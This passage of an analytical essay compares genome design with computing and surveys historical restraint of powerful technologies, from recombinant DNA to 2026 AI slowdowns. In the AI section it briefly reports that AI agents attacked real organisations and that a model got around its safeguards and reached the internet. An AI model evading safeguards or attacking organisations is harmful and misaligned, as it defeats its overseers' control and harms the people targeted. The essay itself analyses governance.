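People who forecast the future of genome design usually look to the computer industry for a precedent. As de Lorenzo and Marliére point out in *The Synthetic Microbiology Caucus* (2018), the people who established synthetic biology in the early 2000s were electrical engineers and computer scientists rather than biologists. Forecasters seldom look to conquerors or corporations, because engineered organisms cannot plan.

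### Standard parts

Drew Endy, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out their programme in a 2005 article, *Foundations for engineering biology*. He wanted biologists to use standard parts and abstraction, which means hiding details that the next person does not need. A programmer can write software without knowing how a transistor works, because other engineers have made sure that the transistor meets its specification. Endy hoped that some biologists would make reliable parts, such as a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. Others could then combine the parts into devices, and the devices into systems, without thinking about DNA sequences.

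Tom Knight, a computer engineer at MIT, had already designed a standard for such parts, called BioBricks. All BioBricks have the same short sequences at their ends, so any two will join, and the result can join to another in the same way. Students in iGEM, a yearly competition, build organisms from a shared collection of BioBricks.

Standard ends guarantee that two parts will connect, but not that they will work together. Wires keep the signals in a circuit apart, whereas the molecules in a cell mix freely and compete for the same energy and protein-making machinery. In 2000 two physicists built a clock from three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, and only about 40 per cent of the cells kept a rhythm. More careful standards help. In 2013 a Californian project that Endy helped to lead published a collection of genetic switches that brought a gene's activity to within a factor of two of the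 target about 93 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, all the switches in a ten-switch device would be in range about half the time.

Marrogi and McCarty write in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* that gene circuits that behave like electrical ones have been a dream for more than 25 years. They say most bioengineers still adjust genes and enzymes found in nature.

### The price of reading DNA and the price of writing it

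The comparison also rested on falling prices. In 2003 the physicist Rob Carlson compared progress in reading and writing DNA with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Frames and comparators*, Torgersen and Schmidt (2013) describe how enthusiasts use such curves to place synthetic biology where computing was in the 1970s or 1980s, with its greatest uses still to come.

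The comparison with computing is fair for reading DNA, or sequencing. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) uses figures for 2001 to 2022 collected by the US National Human Genome Research Institute. According to the institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million to about $525 over that period. If the cost had halved every two years, it would still have been over $70,000. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), the latest update of the curves on Carlson's website, synthesis.cc, features a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of human work to start each run.

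Writing DNA, or synthesis, is far more expensive than reading it. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising synthetic genes in August 2026 for $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair, the unit of length in DNA. At the median price of $0.11, the 3.1 billion base pairs of a human genome would cost about $340 million, or roughly 650,000 times what it cost to read them in 2022. The customer would receive thousands of separate pieces and still have to join them into chromosomes.

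The trend in the cost of writing DNA is also harder to measure. Carlson notes that nobody has released a new synthesis instrument, or relevant performance figures, since 2008. Companies have surely improved the machines they build for themselves, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Prices are a poor substitute because suppliers have often sold DNA for less than it cost them to make (Carlson, in an earlier post on synthesis.cc, 2022), so investors may have subsidized some of the apparent progress.

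Suppliers make a gene by joining short strands of DNA. In the prices Carlson collected, the cheapest strands cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, so most of a gene's price must come from joining the strands, removing errors and running the business. Accuracy matters a great deal for whole genomes. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) reports that one supplier claims an error rate as low as one in 70,000 base pairs. Even at that rate, an *E. coli* genome of 4 million base pairs would contain about 57 errors.

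### From copying genomes to rewriting them

A single error in a genome can stall a project. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made the first bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. The researchers copied the genome of a bacterium that infects goats, with small changes, and put the copy into a cell of a related species. One missing base pair in an essential gene delayed them for weeks.

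According to press reports, the whole effort cost about $40 million. At the median price for August 2026, the genome's DNA would cost about $120,000, or 0.3 per cent of that total. DNA cost more in 2010, but most of the money must still have paid people to work out how to assemble and transfer the genome, and to find out why it failed.

| Year | Organism | Base pairs | What the researchers did | Result |
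|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First synthetic bacterial cell | 1.08 million | Copied a natural genome with small changes | Living cell |
| 2016 | Minimal cell | 531,000 | Removed about half of that genome | Living cell with 473 genes |
| 2019 | Syn61 *E. coli* | 4 million | Replaced over 18,000 codons | Living cell |
| 2025 | Syn57 *E. coli* | 4 million | Replaced over 101,000 codons | Living cell that grows slowly |
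| 2025 | Synthetic yeast | 12 million | Redesigned all 16 chromosomes | Chromosomes work, but not yet all in one cell |
| 2025 | AI-designed viruses of bacteria | About 5,400 | Generated new genomes with AI | 16 of 285 worked |

The minimal cell showed how little biologists understood about the genomes they could now build. Researchers at the Venter Institute wanted to keep only the genes that a cell needs to live and grow. Their first design relied mainly on what was already known about each gene, and it failed to produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes in living bacteria to see which ones the bacteria needed, and succeeded after three rounds of design and testing. When they published the result in 2016, they did not know what 149 of the 473 genes did. Later research has explained some of these genes, but chip designers don't start with a third of their components unexplained.

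The *E. coli* projects tested whether biologists could edit a genome as a programmer edits text. Cells read genes in groups of three letters called codons. The 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a stop signal, so several codons have the same meaning. *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes how a group in Cambridge removed seven codons by replacing every occurrence with a synonym.

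Synonyms are not fully interchangeable, so the Cambridge group could not simply find and replace them. Some of the changes were harmless, but others did severe damage, Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. Some bacterial genes overlap, for example, so a harmless change in one can ruin the other. The group divided the genome into 38 fragments, tested them in living cells, repaired the ones that caused trouble and gradually joined them together. The finished bacterium grows about four times more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*, according to The Brew News, though the researchers expect to speed it up.

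A Harvard group had announced a similar design in 2016, which Scientific American reported under the headline *Most Extensive Reengineering of an Organism’s Genetic Code Now Complete*. The group had made the DNA in 55 fragments but had not yet combined them into one working genome. The Cambridge group began later but finished first. Forecasts that count milestones should therefore distinguish between announcements of designs, sets of DNA fragments and living cells.

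Yeast took longer still. The international project began in 2006, and the sixteenth and last chromosome was ready in 2025, after work by more than 200 researchers, according to Macquarie University's *Hitchhiker’s guide to building life from the genome up*. Some of the problems came from short sequences that the designers had inserted throughout the genome so that they could rearrange it later. *Construction and iterative redesign of synXVI* found that some of these insertions disturbed neighbouring genes that the yeast needed to grow well.

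Researchers must also put all the synthetic chromosomes into one cell. *One Yeast, Sixteen Synthetic Chromosomes, Infinite Possibilities* reports that the most advanced strain has six complete synthetic chromosomes and part of another, or about a third of the genome, while Chemistry World reported a strain with a genome more than half synthetic. Combining chromosomes also revealed new defects, some of which did not appear when each chromosome was in its own strain.

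The British Synthetic Human Genome project has begun with the steps needed to build a single chromosome. *First phase of synthetic human genome project successfully completes* (Moran, 2025) reports that the project completed its first phase in December 2025. The human genome is about 250 times as long as that of yeast, so even a complete synthetic chromosome would leave most of the work undone.

### Genomes designed with AI

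Until recently, genome designers mostly edited sequences that evolution had produced. A genome language model can generate new ones. It learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs from every major branch of life. Evo 2 can process a million letters at once, about the length of the genome that the Venter Institute copied in 2010.

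Its clearest success so far is with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced the results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* in August 2026. Their template was ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes. They trained Evo 2 further on thousands of similar phages, generated thousands of candidate genomes with it and an earlier model, and selected about 300 to build. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), 16 of the 285 designs tested (5.6 per cent) reproduced and stopped the growth of the intended bacteria.

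The model produced phages that were useful as well as new. Some of the 16 killed bacteria faster than ΦX174 in direct competition, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). A mixture of them also worked on bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, and CAS, a scientific information service, reports that a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

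However, half of the working phages had acquired mutations, according to Simon Jackson, who leads phage research at Waikato University in New Zealand. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, he suggested that natural evolution had helped to refine the AI's designs.

A rough calculation shows why larger genomes could be much harder to design. Suppose that a phage works only if all 11 of its genes do, and that each gene works or fails independently. A success rate of 5.6 per cent then means that each gene worked about 77 per cent of the time, since 0.77 to the power of 11 is about 0.056. At the same reliability, a minimal cell with 473 genes would essentially never work. For 5.6 per cent of such cells to live, each gene would have to work 99.4 per cent of the time.

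Real genes do not fail independently, and the calculation is also too pessimistic because it leaves out repair. The Cambridge group could test and fix Syn57 one fragment at a time, so it did not have to get the whole genome right in one attempt. Genome designers could do the same with an AI model's output. They would lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive, but they would not have to wait for a model that makes almost no mistakes.

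ScienceBlog reports that nobody has yet tested Evo 2's bacterial genomes in a cell. The model generated ten sequences of 580,000 base pairs from part of a bacterium's genome. Nearly 70 per cent of their genes resembled known families of proteins, up from 18 per cent with the earlier model. "You cannot design life 70%," the synthetic biologist Nico Claassens remarked in Qazinform's *AI takes a step toward designing synthetic life*.

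In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester, who coordinates the synthetic yeast project, called the phages an important milestone. He thinks such models are beginning to learn the design principles that evolution has encoded. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, doubted that later versions would be much more reliable, because training data are limited. He also objected that the results don't explain why some genomes work and others don't.

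As his last objection suggests, AI has moved genome design far from Endy's programme. Endy wanted parts that people understood well enough to combine, whereas a language model can produce a working genome that nobody understands. Recent AI may therefore be the closer precedent from computing, because it also improved without its developers understanding how it produced each answer. But a chatbot's developers can check millions of answers a day, while genome designers have to grow their designs to test them. The DNA databases also consist almost entirely of genomes that survived natural selection, so they provide few examples of failure for training a model. The 269 phages that did not work could be valuable training data for that reason.

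A plausible genome also may not meet a customer's needs. *From prompts to genomes* distinguishes models that continue a given sequence from those that design to a specification. The phage researchers asked for something similar to ΦX174. A drug company would want a yeast that makes a particular molecule cheaply in a large tank, which is a much more demanding request. In a test closer to the drug company's request, the Arc Institute tried to design DNA that would be more accessible to the cell's machinery in one type of human cell than in another. Four of the 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

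### What the companies sold

Commercial projects have mostly engineered a few genes at a time rather than whole genomes, but they show what happened after the biology worked. The best-known case is artemisinin, a malaria drug that manufacturers extract from sweet wormwood. Jay Keasling's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amyris, a company he co-founded, engineered yeast to make a substance that chemists could turn into the drug. Keasling estimated that this took about 150 person-years. The French company Sanofi began industrial production in 2013.

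By 2015 Sanofi was making no artemisinin with its engineered yeast. The yeast worked as its designers had promised, but farmers had planted more wormwood, and the price of artemisinin from plants had fallen below $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi needed at least $350. Early computers calculated faster than any alternative, whereas engineered microbes often make a substance that a farm or refinery already supplies cheaply.

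Amyris also planned to make diesel from sugar. It forecast production of 40 to 50 million litres of its main ingredient in 2012, then abandoned the forecast early that year because its yeast performed less well in large tanks than in small ones. It turned to cosmetic ingredients and sweeteners, which sell for much more per kilogram, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Biological problems only partly explain the bankruptcy, since Amyris had also spent heavily on its own beauty brands.

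Zymergen used robots and machine learning to test large numbers of engineered microbes. Investors valued it at about $3 billion when it went public in April 2021. In August it said it expected no product revenue that year, partly because customers had trouble using its first product, a film for electronic screens. Ginkgo Bioworks bought it the following year for about $300 million in shares.

Ginkgo is the closest commercial test of the computing comparison. Knight, the inventor of BioBricks, was one of its founders, and it offered to "program" cells for other companies. It told investors that its output was rising and its cost per test was falling by about half each year, a trend it named Knight's Law. It went public in 2021 at a value of about $15 billion, and by the end of 2024 its shares had lost more than 95 per cent of their value. Many technology shares fell when interest rates rose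 in 2022, so the loss can't be attributed to synthetic biology alone. But cheaper tests evidently did not bring in enough customers with valuable products, which Ginkgo needed for the comparison with computing to hold.

One of biotechnology's great successes is human insulin made by bacteria, which went on sale in 1982. Insulin is high-priced and requires few genes, and the alternative was to extract it from the organs of pigs and cattle. Genome design could find similar markets. The Cambridge laboratory hopes that bacteria with a reduced genetic code will make drug manufacturing more reliable by resisting viruses, and will produce new kinds of polymer. A forecaster could learn more from whether such products sell than from the price of DNA.

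### Slow tests, free copies and evolution

A programmer can change a line of code and see the result within seconds. With bacteria, each round of design, building and testing takes days or weeks. A change to a crop takes at least a season to assess, and a new medicine usually takes years. Ten rounds at two weeks each take about five months, while ten rounds with dairy cattle, which first give milk at about two years old, would take more than twenty years. Robots can test many designs at once, but they cannot shorten the time an animal takes to mature.

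Demand for synthetic DNA does not grow the way demand for transistors does, and this affects the price of DNA. Chip makers sell more transistors whenever their customers sell more devices, and this enormous demand paid for each new generation of factories. synthesis.cc's *On DNA and Transistors* explains why gene synthesis has no similar source of growth. A company may need many versions of a gene during development, but once it puts the chosen version into an organism, the organism copies the DNA as it grows, so a successful product creates no further demand for synthetic DNA. Carlson thinks that storing data in DNA may eventually provide the missing market.

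Free copying is also one of biology's great advantages. An engineered yeast cell reproduces itself and the equipment to make its product, whereas a copy of a computer program still needs a computer. But cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and making a product usually slows their growth. A mutant that has stopped making the product can therefore outgrow the rest. If a mutant divides a fraction s more often than the producing cells, then after n generations:

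mutants per producing cell = initial ratio × 2^(s × n)

Suppose one cell in a million is a non-producing mutant, and mutants divide 25 per cent more often than producing cells. The ratio of mutants to producers then doubles every four generations. After 60 generations, roughly the number needed to fill a large industrial tank from a single cell, there are about three mutants for every hundred producers. After 80 generations the two are equally common, and after 100 there are more than thirty mutants for every producer. A manufacturer can manage this by restarting from frozen cells, but computing has no real equivalent of the limit, because a program does not lose its functions when a useless version runs faster.

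Evolution can also repair a poor design, as it may have done with the phages. When biologists let the minimal cell evolve for 2,000 generations, it regained the fitness it had lost when the Venter Institute removed many of its genes. A genome designer can use this to improve an organism without knowing what is wrong with it. But the designer has less control over which solution evolution finds, and the organism may grow well without making anything useful.

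Reproduction matters most outside the laboratory. A software company can correct a faulty program with an update, but nobody can recall a microbe that has established itself in the soil. Many engineered organisms would die out in the soil because wild competitors grow faster, but one that survived could spread and change without further human help. Concern about this led biologists to agree on precautions at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

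### Breeding, modified crops and nanotechnology

Torgersen and Schmidt examine comparisons of synthetic biology to genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and information technology. They focus on how each comparison shapes public debate, rather than whether it is accurate. In their account, people who think of modified crops argue about risk, and people who think of nanotechnology talk about economic progress. Those who think of information technology see a source of gadgets and personal freedom, and may treat the technology itself as beyond question. Scientists and companies therefore have an interest in which comparison becomes popular. Torgersen and Schmidt thought it was too early to say which was most plausible.

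*Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology* (Bauer and Bogner, 2020) found that public dialogues in a European Union project gave more prominence to social progress, and less to risk, ethics and economics, than earlier debates about biotechnology had. This is closest to the nanotechnology pattern. But Torgersen and Schmidt had warned that organised events can differ greatly from arguments that arise on their own, and the AI-designed phages have since prompted two biosecurity experts to call for compulsory screening of DNA orders.

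Nanotechnology is a weak precedent for anything beyond public debate. The term covers sunscreen ingredients, coatings and electronics, which have little in common technically. Even the lesson about debate is uncertain, because Torgersen and Schmidt could not tell whether the many public events about nanotechnology had prevented a conflict or there would have been none anyway.

Selective breeding is old, but it resembles AI genome design because breeders also produce many variants and keep the best without needing to know why they are better. Researchers raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 chickens weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 chickens weighed 4.2. Weight therefore rose by about 3 per cent a year for 48 years, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied it about 17 million times. Breeders can use only the variation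 that exists or arises in animals able to interbreed. Genome designers do not have that limit, but their organisms still have to grow, reproduce and stay healthy, and the same requirements kept breeders' progress gradual.

Modified crops give a better idea than computing of how long a product may take. An industry survey from 2011 found that companies needed about 13 years and $136 million to develop a new engineered trait and get it approved. Synthesizing a gene of 2,000 base pairs costs about $220 at 2026 prices. Even if synthesis became free, a company would still have to find a useful gene, test the plants over many seasons and satisfy regulators.

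Some farmers adopted modified seeds very quickly once they were on sale. American farmers planted herbicide-tolerant varieties on 17 per cent of their soybean land in 1997 and 68 per cent in 2001. In the European Union, public opposition and slow approvals have kept commercial planting to a single type of maize, grown mainly in Spain, although European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya. The biology was the same in both places, so a forecast based only on how well the seeds worked would have been badly wrong about one of them.

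## Have societies held back powerful technologies before?

Useful technologies don't always spread. Europe kept genetically modified crops out of most of its fields even though the seeds worked. Holding back AGI or a dangerous organism worldwide would be much harder. Past attempts at restraint differ in who could build the technology, whether outsiders could detect violations, what people gave up by holding back, and how long the restraint lasted.

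### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked biologists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that added genes from animal viruses.

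Biologists appear to have observed the moratorium, but it lasted only about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace it with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned a few experiments.

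The NIH could withdraw money from universities but had no power over private companies, and it could not easily monitor work in laboratories. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again, and the public learned of the incident months later from a journalist.

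The guidelines delayed most biologists' work. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory to find a secure enough room. Its rivals at the company Genentech and a Californian hospital built the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and produced human insulin first. The NIH began to relax its rules the same year, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments because the feared accidents had not happened.

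Critics objected that the discussion at Asilomar had been too narrow. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and scientists alone had lifted it. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make them with the new techniques, despite having signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

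### Nuclear weapons

Governments considered much stricter control of the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempts between 1944 and 1951 and finds that radical schemes can win broad support. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reproduces two conditions that help: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. It also notes that the destruction of two cities had shown everyone the danger, and that there may be no such demonstration with future technologies before governments have to act.

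The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, produced by an American committee in March 1946, proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. This would have simplified inspection, because any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would have been illegal, whatever its purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and US-Soviet cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators.

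Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The talks had still produced no agreement when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

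Governments later reached more limited agreements, establishing test bans and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, as *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate disarmament.

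In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries gave up the option under American or Soviet protection. But inspectors could check whether countries kept their promise not to build weapons, because the materials are scarce. A bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries can make only in specialised plants, where inspectors can measure what goes in and out.

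Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. They caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium in 1992, but the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Restraint has also applied mostly to countries that had no bomb. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

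### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended almost all production, with more time and money for poorer countries.

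Only a few chemical companies made CFCs on a large scale. DuPont, the biggest, produced about a quarter of the world's supply, yet CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country gained little by refusing to join.

Air measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a banned chemical, was falling more slowly than expected. Researchers then traced about half of the extra emissions to eastern China using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. The restraint has lasted almost forty years, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

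### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to the practice. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

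He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and common laboratory materials, and several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not stop him. The public found out when a reporter noticed his entry in a register of clinical trials. An edited child looks like any other, so a more secretive scientist might never have been caught. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and a third edited child was born that year.

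Prospective parents have given up little so far by forgoing embryo editing, because few would need it. Couples who carry an inherited disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none that explicitly permitted them. No further birth has come to light, but that is weak evidence of restraint because a breach is easy to hide. The incentive to edit embryos may also be growing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

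### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but organisms use only one. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that attack bacteria, might fail to stop it because they recognise molecules by their shape.

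In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to build one until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. A mirror bacterium would also have a handicap, because it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it. Nobody has observed one, so both the danger and the handicap are inferences from ordinary biology.

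Nobody can build a mirror organism yet, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, puts its possible creation ten to thirty years away. RAND's researchers oppose the usual approach of waiting for harms and then managing them. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that once one viable organism existed, the knowledge to reproduce it could spread quickly and make containment impossible. RAND's strategy, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that the materials are available worldwide and that there are few reliable early warning signs, so it recommends that the United States work with China from the start.

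Biologists would give up very little if they stopped short of making a living mirror cell. They could still make individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could be useful as drugs. But it is hard to decide where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help companies make such drugs, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that experts almost unanimously oppose mirror life and that preventing it is still proving difficult.

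Scientists discussed the dangers of mirror organisms at a conference in Singapore in September 2026, according to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Proposals now include refusing to fund work on these organisms and controlling orders for unusual biochemical components. The restraint has held so far, but it has not really been tested because nobody has been able to make a mirror organism.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

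AI companies, by contrast, are trying to restrain something they already sell. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Promises made by one company are usually weak in this way, because that company bears the whole disadvantage of keeping them while its rivals carry on.

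Several companies slowed down that summer anyway, after AI agents attacked real organisations. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in a motor race, though no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading companies, called for a more deliberate pace. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

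Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with government support, and that governments then seek an understanding with China.

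The White House has also relied on voluntary measures. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, so one company could pass a far easier audit than another.

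On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, so the actual loss should be smaller. Anthropic also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

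Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new products on schedule in November. Embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic has begun working, could check whether a training run had started, but they would find it harder to establish when it would otherwise have started.

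Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months and needed each one to develop the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen its cycle by about 12 per cent, and the proposed law by 50 to 75 per cent. In practice the company could keep working with older models, so the wait would slow it less. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts.

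*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to pause as soon as possible and for the United States to seek a deal with China. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Their disagreement depends on how quickly researchers can learn to control advanced AI and on whether China would accept a deal. Soviet leaders suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American advantage, and Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect the same of Amodei's proposal to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American controls on exports to it.

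On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would first need to agree on how to measure that difference, which is much harder than counting days or weighing uranium.

### Is restraint common, or only cheap?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who fear AI have dismissed restraint too quickly. According to Matuschak's notes of the same title, she points out that safety concerns have slowed many technologies of great economic value, including medical research. For example, American rules effectively blocked vaccines against strep A bacteria from 1979 until the mid-2000s, although strep A kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Many countries have also restricted nuclear power and prohibited human cloning. Regulators,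 funders and professional disapproval can stop a project without a treaty, so a list of famous treaties leaves out most of this restraint.

Grace's examples refute the claim that societies never give up valuable technology for safety, but stopping everyone is harder. When Europe refused modified crops, farmers in the Americas kept planting them, and a country that gives up nuclear power does not prevent its neighbours from building reactors. Restraint across most of the world lasted longest when people gave up little, as with CFCs and embryo editing, or when the materials were scarce, as with nuclear weapons. Recombinant DNA was valuable and needed only ordinary laboratory supplies, and biologists held back completely for only seven months.

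AI is at least as valuable to the companies that build it, and in 2026 their voluntary delays have lasted weeks or months. Controlling the chips that AI needs is more promising. The most advanced ones come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so governments could count and track the chips somewhat as they do uranium. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and an inspector would need to know which. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with fewer chips every year, so any limit based on chips would have to keep getting stricter.

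A short delay can still be useful if people use it to prepare. The biologists of 1974 worked out safety rules before they resumed. They already had sealed rooms for work with dangerous germs. They also knew they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, although developing a suitable strain took until 1976. AI developers would have to spend much of any delay working out what the equivalent precautions are. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to restrain AI capabilities but opposes giving up technical safety work to pursue it.

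## How accurate are forecasts made from precedents?

People often forecast from analogies, but researchers have seldom tested how often such forecasts come true. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) looked for earlier tests and found very few, so they ran their own, using labour disputes, business deals and other conflicts.

### Experiments with analogies and base rates

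Green and Armstrong recruited specialists in conflict and in forecasting, mostly through e-mail lists, and sent them descriptions of eight real conflicts. In one, nurses were threatening to strike over pay, and in another, a country was threatening to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong disguised conflicts that had already ended if they thought participants might recognise them.

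Some participants simply chose the outcome they expected. Others first listed similar conflicts they knew about, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and noted which of the possible outcomes it matched. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. This method, which they call structured analogies, was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided judgement and 28 per cent for guessing.

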